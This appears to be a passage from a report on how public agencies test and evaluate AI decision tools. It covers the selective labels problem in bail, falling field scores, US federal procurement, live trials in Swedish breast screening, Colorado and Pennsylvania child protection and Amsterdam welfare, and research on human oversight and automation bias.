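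Computers have become much faster since then, and slow decisions are easier to test than flight controls. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system handling one input a day could meet their requirement after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A benefits agency can replay old claims as fast as its computers allow, but Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct. For a disputed unemployment claim, that takes an adjudicator most of an hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly concluded that simulation makes it possible to test huge numbers of cases. The main doubt, they thought, then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the method of judging the answers is right.

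Engineers still have to decide whether to use such systems, so they keep designs simple and change trusted designs in small steps, leaving each version in service long enough to build up a record. They also avoid depending on any single piece of software to be nearly perfect. UK guidelines for nuclear power at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a separate safety mechanism had to supply the rest of the protection. Engineers can also set out the evidence in a structured argument, known as a safety case.

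Civil aviation certifiers looked mainly at how developers had written and checked the software, and did not require them to demonstrate a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to requiring extreme reliability but accepting weaker evidence for it. They argued that regulators who cannot confirm a failure rate should say so and treat the launch as a political decision about acceptable risk. That seems right to the extent that the public bears the risk, though few regulators would want to be that frank.

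Several of these methods are harder to use with AI because large models are complex and retraining one is a major change. Mathematical proof, like verification, needs an exact specification, which many AI tasks lack. The separate safety mechanism carries over best. For example, if an AI suggests new routes for aircraft, a short program could reject any route that brings two aircraft too close together. Engineers can test that program far more thoroughly than the AI, but it only protects against the dangers its designers thought to include.

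### Outcomes that nobody observed

Testers can count failures only if they can recognize them, which is often impossible in bail decisions. A judge who decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail is partly predicting whether the defendant will come to court. The court finds out whether the defendant would have come only if the judge releases them, because guards bring jailed defendants to court.

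In 2017, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded as "labels" for a model to learn from. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is also pervasive outside criminal justice. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

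In a hypothetical court, judges see 1,000 defendants and release 700, of whom 105 (15%) fail to appear. A proposed algorithm would also release 700, including 600 of the people the judges released, 72 of whom fail to appear. The judges jailed the other 100. If all of them would have come to court, the algorithm's failure rate is 72 in 700, or about 10%. If none would have, it is 172 in 700, or about 25%. The algorithm has a lower failure rate than the judges only if fewer than 33 of the 100 would have failed to appear, and the court's records cannot show whether that is true.

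The 100 detained defendants might not have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released, because judges act partly on unrecorded information, such as whether a defendant's family came to the hearing. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information produces misleading evaluations.

One partial remedy relies on courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that judges see similar defendants. The 2017 work and a later study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues both used it, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) recounts. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants and another releases 60%. A researcher can take the 80 in every 100 whom the lenient judge released, remove the 20 the algorithm considers riskiest, and compare the remaining 60 with the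 60 whom the strict judge released. All of these people were released, so their outcomes are known. However, this comparison cannot test an algorithm that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained. Researchers never observe how some defendants would behave if released. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018).

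A more modest remedy is to report a range of results. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) allows for a hidden factor that influences both the judge's decision and the defendant's behavior, so an analyst can see how strong that factor would have to be to reverse the conclusion. This is probably the most honest way to present such an evaluation, though it may not satisfy a court that wants a yes or no.

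Developers who need a complete dataset often fill in missing outcomes, such as whether a detained defendant would have come to court. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) tested five ways of filling in or excluding these outcomes on 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. One method treats all detained defendants as people who would have come to court, and another treats them all as people who would not. A third drops them. A fourth drops them but gives extra weight to released defendants who resemble them, and the fifth copies the outcomes of similar released defendants. Each method depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

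On the cases with known outcomes, every model scored between about 10 and 11.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is no better than chance. These scores are weak, and the choice of method barely affected them. But the method did change the models' risk predictions for defendants, sometimes more than the choice of model did. A court comparing test scores would see five nearly equal products, even though some of them would treat the same defendant quite differently.

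Shadow mode produces newer cases with the same outcomes missing, because the judge still makes every decision. The court eventually learns who was right when the AI recommends jail and the judge releases the defendant, but not when the AI recommends release and the judge orders jail.

A panel of experts does not help much with bail decisions either. Senior adjudicators can often work out the right answer in a benefits case from the law and the file, but senior judges reviewing bail cases would only add their own predictions. To see how the people it detains would behave if released, a court would have to release some of them, ideally chosen at random from borderline cases, as in a randomized trial.

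### Why scores fall in the field

A vendor usually arrives with a test score. Agencies should expect a lower one on their own cases, even from an honest vendor.

The best-known example is a hospital model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software holds patient records at many US hospitals, offered the model and reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a common measure, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays and in 2021 reported a score of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it raised alerts on 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Epic later overhauled the model, so these figures are out of date, but hundreds of hospitals had been using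 it before an independent team published the comparison.

One common cause of inflated scores is leakage, where a model has information during testing that it will not have in use. Steging and Zbiegień removed the bail amount and bail status from their data for this reason. The status "forfeited", for example, records that the defendant has already failed to appear. A model that could see that field would score well in tests but be useless at the hearing, when the field is still empty. Leaks may be harder to spot with language models, because the test questions and answers may have been in the training text.

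A system may also be used on people or places unlike those in its training data. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a model that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Officials found that it struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to have trouble in regions unlike those in its training images.

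A change in the mix of cases can make a system unreliable even if every individual case looks familiar. Suppose a vendor tests a fraud detector on 1,000 fraudulent claims and 1,000 honest ones. It flags 900 of the fraudulent claims and 100 of the honest ones, so nine in ten flags are correct. An agency then uses it on 10,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent. With the same error rates, the detector flags 180 of the 200 fraudulent claims and 980 of the 9,800 honest ones, so more than five in six flags fall on honest people. Srinivasan and Laird blame the failure of California's fraud tool on an extremely high rate of false alarms, but when fraud is rare, a moderate rate is enough to cause the same failure.

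A high score may also measure the wrong thing. Court records show a missed hearing the same way whether the defendant fled or missed a bus. A model that predicts missed hearings accurately may mostly be finding people without cars, and a reminder and a bus ticket might help them more than jail. Collecting more data does not solve this, since it may only make the model better at predicting the wrong outcome. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, call such measures "brittle proxies". They want agencies to ask the people involved what matters to them, such as whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework, before choosing what to measure. Their method is a proposal without field results, illustrated with a hypothetical hiring tool at a railway, but asking people before choosing measures seems right.

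Averages can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose an AI gets 6% of claims wrong, against 8% for staff, but gets 20% wrong among the 5% of claims that involve an interpreter. A panel that checks 1,000 random claims will see about 50 of these and find about ten errors. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 33%, so the estimate is rough even if the panel examines this group separately. An agency can get a better estimate by checking extra claims from small groups. It should choose the groups beforehand, because if it looks at twenty of them afterwards, one will often look bad by chance.

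### How US agencies test the AI they buy

GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal departments and agencies and interviewed officials at a fifth. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, and much of the evidence is officials' own accounts. Officials at all five said they had trouble working out how to test AI before and after signing a contract. NIST officials said no well-defined, universal tests exist. Staff of a Department of Veterans Affairs program that helps assess benefits claims said they lacked the technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing a vendor.

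Some agencies lost the chance to test a system because of how they bought it. FEMA wanted an AI tool to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract under which it could not require testing after the award. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, received a chatbot as an extra with maintenance software it was buying anyway. GSA had never defined a requirement for a chatbot, so it had no specification to test against. The Pentagon's Maven program, which uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, began without well-defined requirements, and its officials found that they could not hold vendors accountable.

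Other examples are more encouraging. Maven later gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger contracts. GSA runs a fixed set of tests on the models in its chatbot service, partly to see whether a new version justifies its higher price. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in survey answers because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost. Vendors have little reason to compare their products with what an agency already has.

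The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI (separate from the one that defines high-impact AI) says agencies should test products before awarding contracts and keep monitoring them afterwards. For independent evaluations, agencies should use data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles the data the product will handle in real use as closely as possible. GAO cites this guidance but gives no example of an agency following it.

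Keeping test data from the vendor is difficult when an agency buys AI as a service, as many do, because every test case passes through the vendor's servers. A contract can forbid the vendor to keep the cases or train on them, but the agency has little way to check. Using cases more recent than the model's training data helps, as does giving vendors only an overall result, since a vendor that learns which cases its product failed can tune the product to them. The agency should also replace part of the test set before each new purchase.

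A good private test set takes a lot of staff time to build. If two senior adjudicators each decide the same 1,000 claims at the usual pace of 50 a week, each of them needs 20 weeks. Agencies that make similar decisions could share the work, but the ones GAO examined were not systematically recording or sharing what they had learned from buying AI. FEMA's staff told their imaging vendor about the trouble with dwellings but did not document it, and FEMA then kept the vendor for another year.

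## What have trials in live public services found?

To find out what staff will do with an AI system's output, and what then happens to the people concerned, an agency needs a trial on live cases, with similar cases handled without the system for comparison. Even a good private test set cannot show these things.

Few public bodies have run live trials. Three that have are Sweden's breast screening program, a child protection agency in Colorado and Amsterdam's welfare department. How much each learned depended largely on whether it could see what happened to the people the system did not flag. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms in the end, and a child in danger may turn up in a hospital. But a city that approves a welfare application without investigating it may never learn that something was wrong with it.

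### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram. Two radiologists normally read each scan, although breast radiologists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), led by the radiologist Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested whether AI could decide which scans need a second reader. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard two radiologists (HealthDay, 2026).

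In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, the AI could not clear a woman or call her back by itself.

The obvious danger was that the program would give a low score to a scan showing cancer, and the single radiologist would then miss the cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the early safety analysis that the trial's protocol provided for. It covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. The ratio between the two rates was 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5), so the researchers could not yet claim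 an improvement, but they reported the result as evidence that detection had not declined. Radiologists called back 2.2% of the women in the AI group for further tests and 2.0% in the other group. In both groups, 1.5% of women were false positives, called back although they had no cancer.

With all the women included, the difference in detection was larger and statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Reading work fell by 44%, from 200 readings per 100 women to about 112, which implies that roughly 12 scans in 100 went to a second radiologist.

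The last analysis took longest because it counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. These cancers tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the comparison in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* after every woman had completed two years of follow-up. The table combines the final detection rates with their results, as reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and by the medical reference service Epocrates.

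| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers, total | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not call back) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

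The trial mainly tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. AI-supported reading met that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since chance alone would often produce a gap of 11 between two groups of this size. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, but that figure is based on even fewer cases.

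The extra cancers found with AI are hard to interpret. With about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists using AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers over the next two years. So without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found in those two years. Some would have appeared at the next screening or later, and those women were treated earlier because of the AI. Others might never have caused harm, so those women may have been treated unnecessarily. Finding these harmless cancers, known as overdiagnosis, raises a program's measured sensitivity as much as finding dangerous ones.

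The expert panel thinks the benefit is genuine, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is some reassurance, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have harmed anyone can look the same. Results from the women's next screening would help more, because if AI found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should then find fewer of them in the AI group.

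An offline study could not have produced most of these findings. In 2021, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later developed interval cancer, and checked whether it marked the right spot (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*). Such a study can show that the AI could have helped, but not whether a busy radiologist would have believed the mark, or how many healthy women the same radiologist would have called back because of other marks. This study also could not measure false alarms, because it included only women with interval cancer.

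Many Swedish regions had already begun using AI-supported screening when the interval-cancer results came out, according to Lund University, which expected more to follow. The cancer news service ecancer reports that the researchers think the findings could justify adoption, particularly where staff are short. That seems right for a program that already has two radiologists read each scan. A program with only one radiologist per scan could still use AI to help find cancers, but it has no second reading to save, so it could not expect anything like a 44% cut in work.

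### Child protection in Colorado

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and cannot visit every family. Staff often have minutes to decide whether to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether a risk score would help them decide. The trial took place in Larimer County, Colorado, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which runs a similar, better-known tool in Pittsburgh. Douglas County, also in Colorado, had begun a year-long randomized trial of a related tool in 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

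Researchers at that center also built the Larimer tool, which predicted the chance that the agency would remove a child from home within two years and reported it as a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The developers trained the tool on about 500,000 past referrals. It used a family's history with the agency and some data on social services, but no information about the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all of this data, so the score was mainly a summary of old records.

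In Larimer, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports. During the trial, one member entered each report's number in the tool, which showed scores only for families in the intervention group. The team discussed reports about control families as usual. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again, which matters because the same families are often reported repeatedly. A study in another agency had randomly assigned each day's team to see scores or not, so repeatedly reported families were more likely to receive a score at some point, which made the difference between the groups less clear.

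The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. About 170 workers took part, compared with a single judge in the bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

#### What happened to the children

Grimon and Mills linked the agency's files to statewide hospital records, which was probably the best decision in the design. An agency records harm mostly in the families it investigates, which is the selective labels problem again. Hospital records include injured children whether or not a social worker has visited them.

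The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit into one index of harm, including emergency admissions, injuries, and visits involving drugs or alcohol. For children whose teams could see the score, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but the corresponding probability was 7%, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimates showed reductions in all six kinds of visit.

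The share of children in the worst 1% of the whole sample fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison or the combined index in advance. In 2020, the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans, listed hospital visits for injury among many other outcomes. The researchers defined the hospital measures in detail in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they had the records.

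The researchers found no significant change in how often people reported the children again or how often the agency removed them from home. Removals were so rare that the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in them.

The estimates have also changed between drafts. A 2022 version estimated a 32% fall in injury hospitalizations, as quoted in Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). The same draft found that teams with the score investigated fewer high-scoring children, a pattern the blog called "confusing and even disconcerting". Grimon and Mills later traced that pattern to 544 children whose cases had gone to an overflow group that never consulted the tool, and removed them from the sample. They also withdrew a claim that the fall in differences between demographic groups was highly significant, because the claim came from an error in how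 their statistical software handled the test. They deserve credit for explaining these corrections, but a result that has changed this much is less certain than a single percentage suggests.

#### How the workers used the score

Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and having it barely changed how often they investigated high-scoring children. Many of these children's families already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little.

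The teams seem to have become better at choosing which families to investigate, in ways the score did not capture. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, the harm index was lower when they had seen the score, which suggests they were missing fewer children in danger. Among those they did investigate, the share in whom investigators found an injury rose from 6% to 11%. The hospital effect was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the team had noted uncertainty.

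Teams that saw the score were more likely to mention siblings and custody in their notes, and to use words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so that they could consider what had changed. This is plausible, and it would explain why a summary of existing records could help. However, they cannot rule out that seeing any number reminded people to check the history. The registry entry originally included groups that would see an explanation with or without the score, which would have helped to test this, but the county asked to drop them for practical reasons.

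The trial could not directly test whether the agency would have done better by following the score more closely, because the law requires workers to investigate some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favored the algorithm. The teams with the tool did slightly better than this hypothetical system, but the difference was within the margin of error. Their claim that people and the algorithm together do better than people alone is well supported, but the evidence that they do better than the algorithm alone is only suggestive.

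The evidence on race is weaker still. Without the score, teams were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with the score this gap largely disappeared. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups being compared had just 23.

#### Would it work in another county?

Larimer had several advantages. Managers encouraged staff to use the tool, trainers had shown them cases where the score would be misleading, and teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available. The designers left the current allegation out of the score, so workers knew what information they had that the tool lacked. The county's population is 92% white, its household income is above average, and it investigates 30% of reports, compared with 50% nationally.

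A second trial shows that a similar tool can help in a different way. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomized 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors there saw the score alongside the standard records. Children with the highest predicted risk did receive more services and more foster-care placements. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no sign of wider racial disparities.

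Together, the two trials strengthen the evidence that such scores can help child protection staff. They also show that an agency can't predict from one county's results how its own workers will respond. A county that wants to avoid foster care might welcome Larimer's result and be alarmed by Northampton's, even though the tools look similar. A drop in later reports is also a less direct measure of children's safety than a drop in injuries, because a child in foster care lives with different adults and may come to the agency's attention in different ways.

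### Welfare applications in Amsterdam

Amsterdam investigates welfare applications that look doubtful. In 2021, the city began an experiment to show that AI could help choose which applications to investigate without treating groups unfairly. Its model, Smart Check, flagged applications for staff to investigate.

The city took unusual care. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a privacy assessment, a human rights impact assessment and an ethical review. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post about the project, describes the model as an "explainable boosting machine" that weighed 15 criteria, none of them sensitive characteristics. In this type of model, each factor contributes separately to the score, so staff can see what raised it.

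Leaving out sensitive characteristics did not prevent bias. In the city's tests, the model wrongly singled out some groups more than others. According to the blog, these were migrants and men. The developers then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence to spread the model's mistakes more evenly across groups, and the city moved on to a pilot with live applications.

Some bias remained in the pilot, including bias against women, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The blog reports that the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, which would be a reversal of the original problem. The city also judged the system ineffective, according to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. Amsterdam abandoned the system, and the register gives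 September 2023 as the end date.

One likely reason a correction that worked in testing fails with real applicants is that it balances errors only in the data the developers have. Suppose a model wrongly flags 14% of honest foreign applicants and 10% of honest Dutch ones, and reweighting brings both rates to 12% in the old files. Those files come from investigations, and officials choose whom to investigate, so they can differ a great deal from the ordinary flow of applications. If honest Dutch applicants in the live pilot more often have, say, a complicated address history than those in the files did, their rate rises above 12% and the two groups' rates no longer match. Reweighting also makes the model less likely to flag foreign applicants, which can leave honest Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often than honest foreign ones.

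Chance is another possible reason. In a pilot with 1,000 honest applicants, half of them women, a model might wrongly flag 70 women and 50 men. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty, even if the model treated the sexes identically. With five characteristics to check, the probability of at least one such gap is about 23%. A short pilot can therefore reveal a large bias, but both the pilot and the test that made the model look fair are poor at distinguishing a moderate bias from chance.

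The city could justify stopping without settling this question, because Smart Check was not effective and so offered little to weigh against its unfairness. Had it spared many honest people an investigation, officials would have faced a difficult choice about how much unfairness to accept in return. An agency that had relied on the corrected test results alone would have put the model into regular use believing that it was fair.

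Such a comparison can easily leave out bias among caseworkers, who may also single out some groups when they pick applications to investigate. Few offices measure this bias. Larimer's trial could detect uneven treatment by unaided staff because the researchers could see the control group's scores but the teams could not. A welfare office could do the same by running the model in shadow mode and investigating a random sample of the applications that neither the model nor the caseworkers flagged.

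Amsterdam's experience is evidence against the common assumption that a public body can make a model safe to use by following good practice during development. The city followed more of it than most, but still needed the pilot to find out whether its model was safe. This was one model in one city, with its own rules and records, so it does not establish that every fraud model will be unfair. In response to a public records request, the city also gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. Agencies rarely release this much about a failure, and other cities can learn from it without repeating the experiment.

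### Deciding before the outcomes arrive

Public bodies tend to decide whether to keep a system long before anyone knows its most important effects. Larimer gave the tool to all its teams when the trial ended in March 2022. The county had seen staff use it for 17 months but did not know whether it kept children safer. Six months later, the researchers were still preparing to receive the hospital records. The county was also considering how to treat families fairly. Medical Xpress (2022) carried an Associated Press report that the county planned to share scores with the families concerned if it went ahead, and quoted a county manager saying it would be unethical not to. Allegheny County listed Larimer among the places using such tools in April 2024.

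The expansion also made the effect harder to measure. The hospital data ended in June 2022, so the researchers could track injuries only briefly among children who entered the trial in its last months, and they saw no effect in that group. Longer follow-up would not have fixed this completely, because after the expansion children from the control group could receive a score if someone reported them again.

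A county in this position could instead give the tool to every newly reported family but keep the original assignment for families already in the trial until researchers have a few years of hospital records. If Larimer's estimate is right, teams with the score prevented about 3.4 injury admissions per 100 children, so withholding it from 500 children for a similar period would lead to about 17 admissions that the tool could have prevented. Some officials would find that unacceptable, and others would reply that they do not yet know whether the estimate is right.

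Slow outcomes are also a problem for AI in particular because the product changes while researchers wait. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on mammograms from Norway's screening program. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, and the older one to 87.1%. The shares of interval cancers given the top score were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

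A region that installs the newer version is using a triage rule that the Swedish trial never tested. Version 2.1 appears better because it would send more of the cancers to two radiologists. But if it also gives the top score to more healthy women, it will save less work. Radiologists may also read scans that score below 10 less carefully if they come to think those scans are almost certainly clear. A region can check the first problem in a few days by running both versions on last year's scans and counting how many get the top score from each. To check the second, it has to keep counting interval cancers for at least two years.

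## How much protection does a human decision-maker give?

Officials often answer doubts about an AI system by saying that a person makes the decision, as Nevada's officials did about their appeals tool and the Federal Aviation Administration has about SMART. That person protects the public from the AI's mistakes only by noticing them and making a better decision. Researchers have tested how well people do this, using a county court, hospitals and online experiments, and the results are mixed.

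### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official called a commissioner sees people shortly after their arrest and either releases them on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or sets cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab gave the commissioner a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen half of these hearings, and none in the other half.

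The PSA is much simpler than a modern AI model. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new offense, plus a warning flag for violence. A formula that reflects local policy then turns the scores and flag into a recommendation.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They could calculate the PSA's recommendation in every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it.

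| Commissioner's decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The recommendation changed few of the commissioner's decisions, and the commissioner still departed from it in about a quarter of cases, so a person was making the decisions. It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because some decisions prevent the outcome from being observed (the selective labels problem).

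Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the commissioner gives 700 of them a signature bond. Without the PSA, 150 of those 700 miss court, and with it, 140 do. If 250 people in each group would have missed court on a signature bond, the commissioner made 350 mistakes without the PSA (150 releases of people who missed court and 200 unnecessary bail orders) and 330 with it. If the number was 300, the totals are 300 and 280. Nobody knows the true totals, but the PSA group has 20 fewer mistakes in both cases.

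In the real data, the commissioner's error rate was nearly the same with and without the PSA. The differences were not significant for missed hearings, new offenses or new violent offenses.

The PSA never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have compared with the commissioner. Even so, the PSA alone would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did. For missed hearings, the commissioner alone was clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail order counts as at least 1.6 times as bad as a risky release. For violent offenses, that threshold was only 0.35. Llama 3, a 2024 language model, was also too harsh when given the PSA's inputs. A current model that could read the whole case file might do better.

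*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported similar final results. Among people with the second-highest score for new offenses, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58% when the commissioner did not. But neither the share of all defendants who committed a new offense (28% with the PSA, 27% without) nor the number of days in jail changed significantly. The researchers' best guess is that the PSA did not sort people by risk very well and that bail affected the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, in which case even perfect advice could not have achieved much.

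The commissioner protected some defendants from a harsh tool, mainly by disregarding it. But the commissioner was just as accurate without the tool, so the county could have given them the same protection by not using it. One weakness of the trial is that the same person decided cases with and without the score. Someone who sees a score in half of the hearings may start to apply its logic in the others, which would hide some of its effect. The county did not wait for the results. According to MDRC (2023), a research organization, officials could see the PSA in all assessed cases from January 2020, four years before the final report.

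*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from the same team's second trial, held in four Utah counties where judges decide from paper files without a hearing. The judges were much harsher than the PSA. Without seeing it, they set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases, and when they saw it, they did so in 46.1%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how one values the harms, and the decisions made with the PSA look better the more weight one gives to the harm of cash bail itself. In both places judges moved a little toward the advice, which made them harsher toward high-scoring defendants in Wisconsin and more lenient in Utah.

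### People and AI together

Courts are only one setting, and the PSA is an old-fashioned tool. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual results. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

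*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination trailed it by 0.54. People who are better at the task can probably tell which suggestions to ignore, while those who are worse at it will reject good advice and accept bad advice.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 run covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure is much less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. It also slightly overstates how well the better performer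 does, since the researchers pick the better performer after seeing the scores, and some come out ahead by luck. The two analyses agree even though they draw on almost entirely separate sets of studies.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three trials with doctors that had similar results. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. The third, from 2026, tested AI that gave its opinion either before or after the doctor's. Doctors did better with the AI in both cases, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

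Today's models are stronger than the ones in most of these trials, so AI will outperform human decision-makers on more and more tasks. On those tasks, an agency cannot assume that adding a person makes the average decision more accurate. It needs another reason to include one, such as catching the rare disastrous error.

### Automation bias

A human decision-maker may act on a system's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Both are forms of automation bias. Researchers usually measure the first by counting cases in which someone switched from the right answer to the system's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of medical studies in which faulty advice raised the risk of a wrong judgment by 26%.

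Some experiments find far larger effects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports one in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. The most experienced radiologists did best, but even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

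*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a benefits office. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about food benefits. A control group answered without a chatbot and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written these suggestions in advance, so they could set the accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

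With the most accurate chatbots, caseworkers got 76% right, a gain of 27 percentage points. But on the easiest questions, which caseworkers usually answered correctly alone, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. They also rejected good advice, getting 35% of the hardest questions wrong even when the chatbot was always right. Together, these errors suggest that caseworkers could not easily tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. They were answering a quiz without their usual reference tools, so the size of these effects could be quite different in an office.

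Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because online volunteers have little reason to check the AI's output. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, found that judges often overrode the scores and showed little sign of over-reliance. In one study, the scores' influence declined over time.

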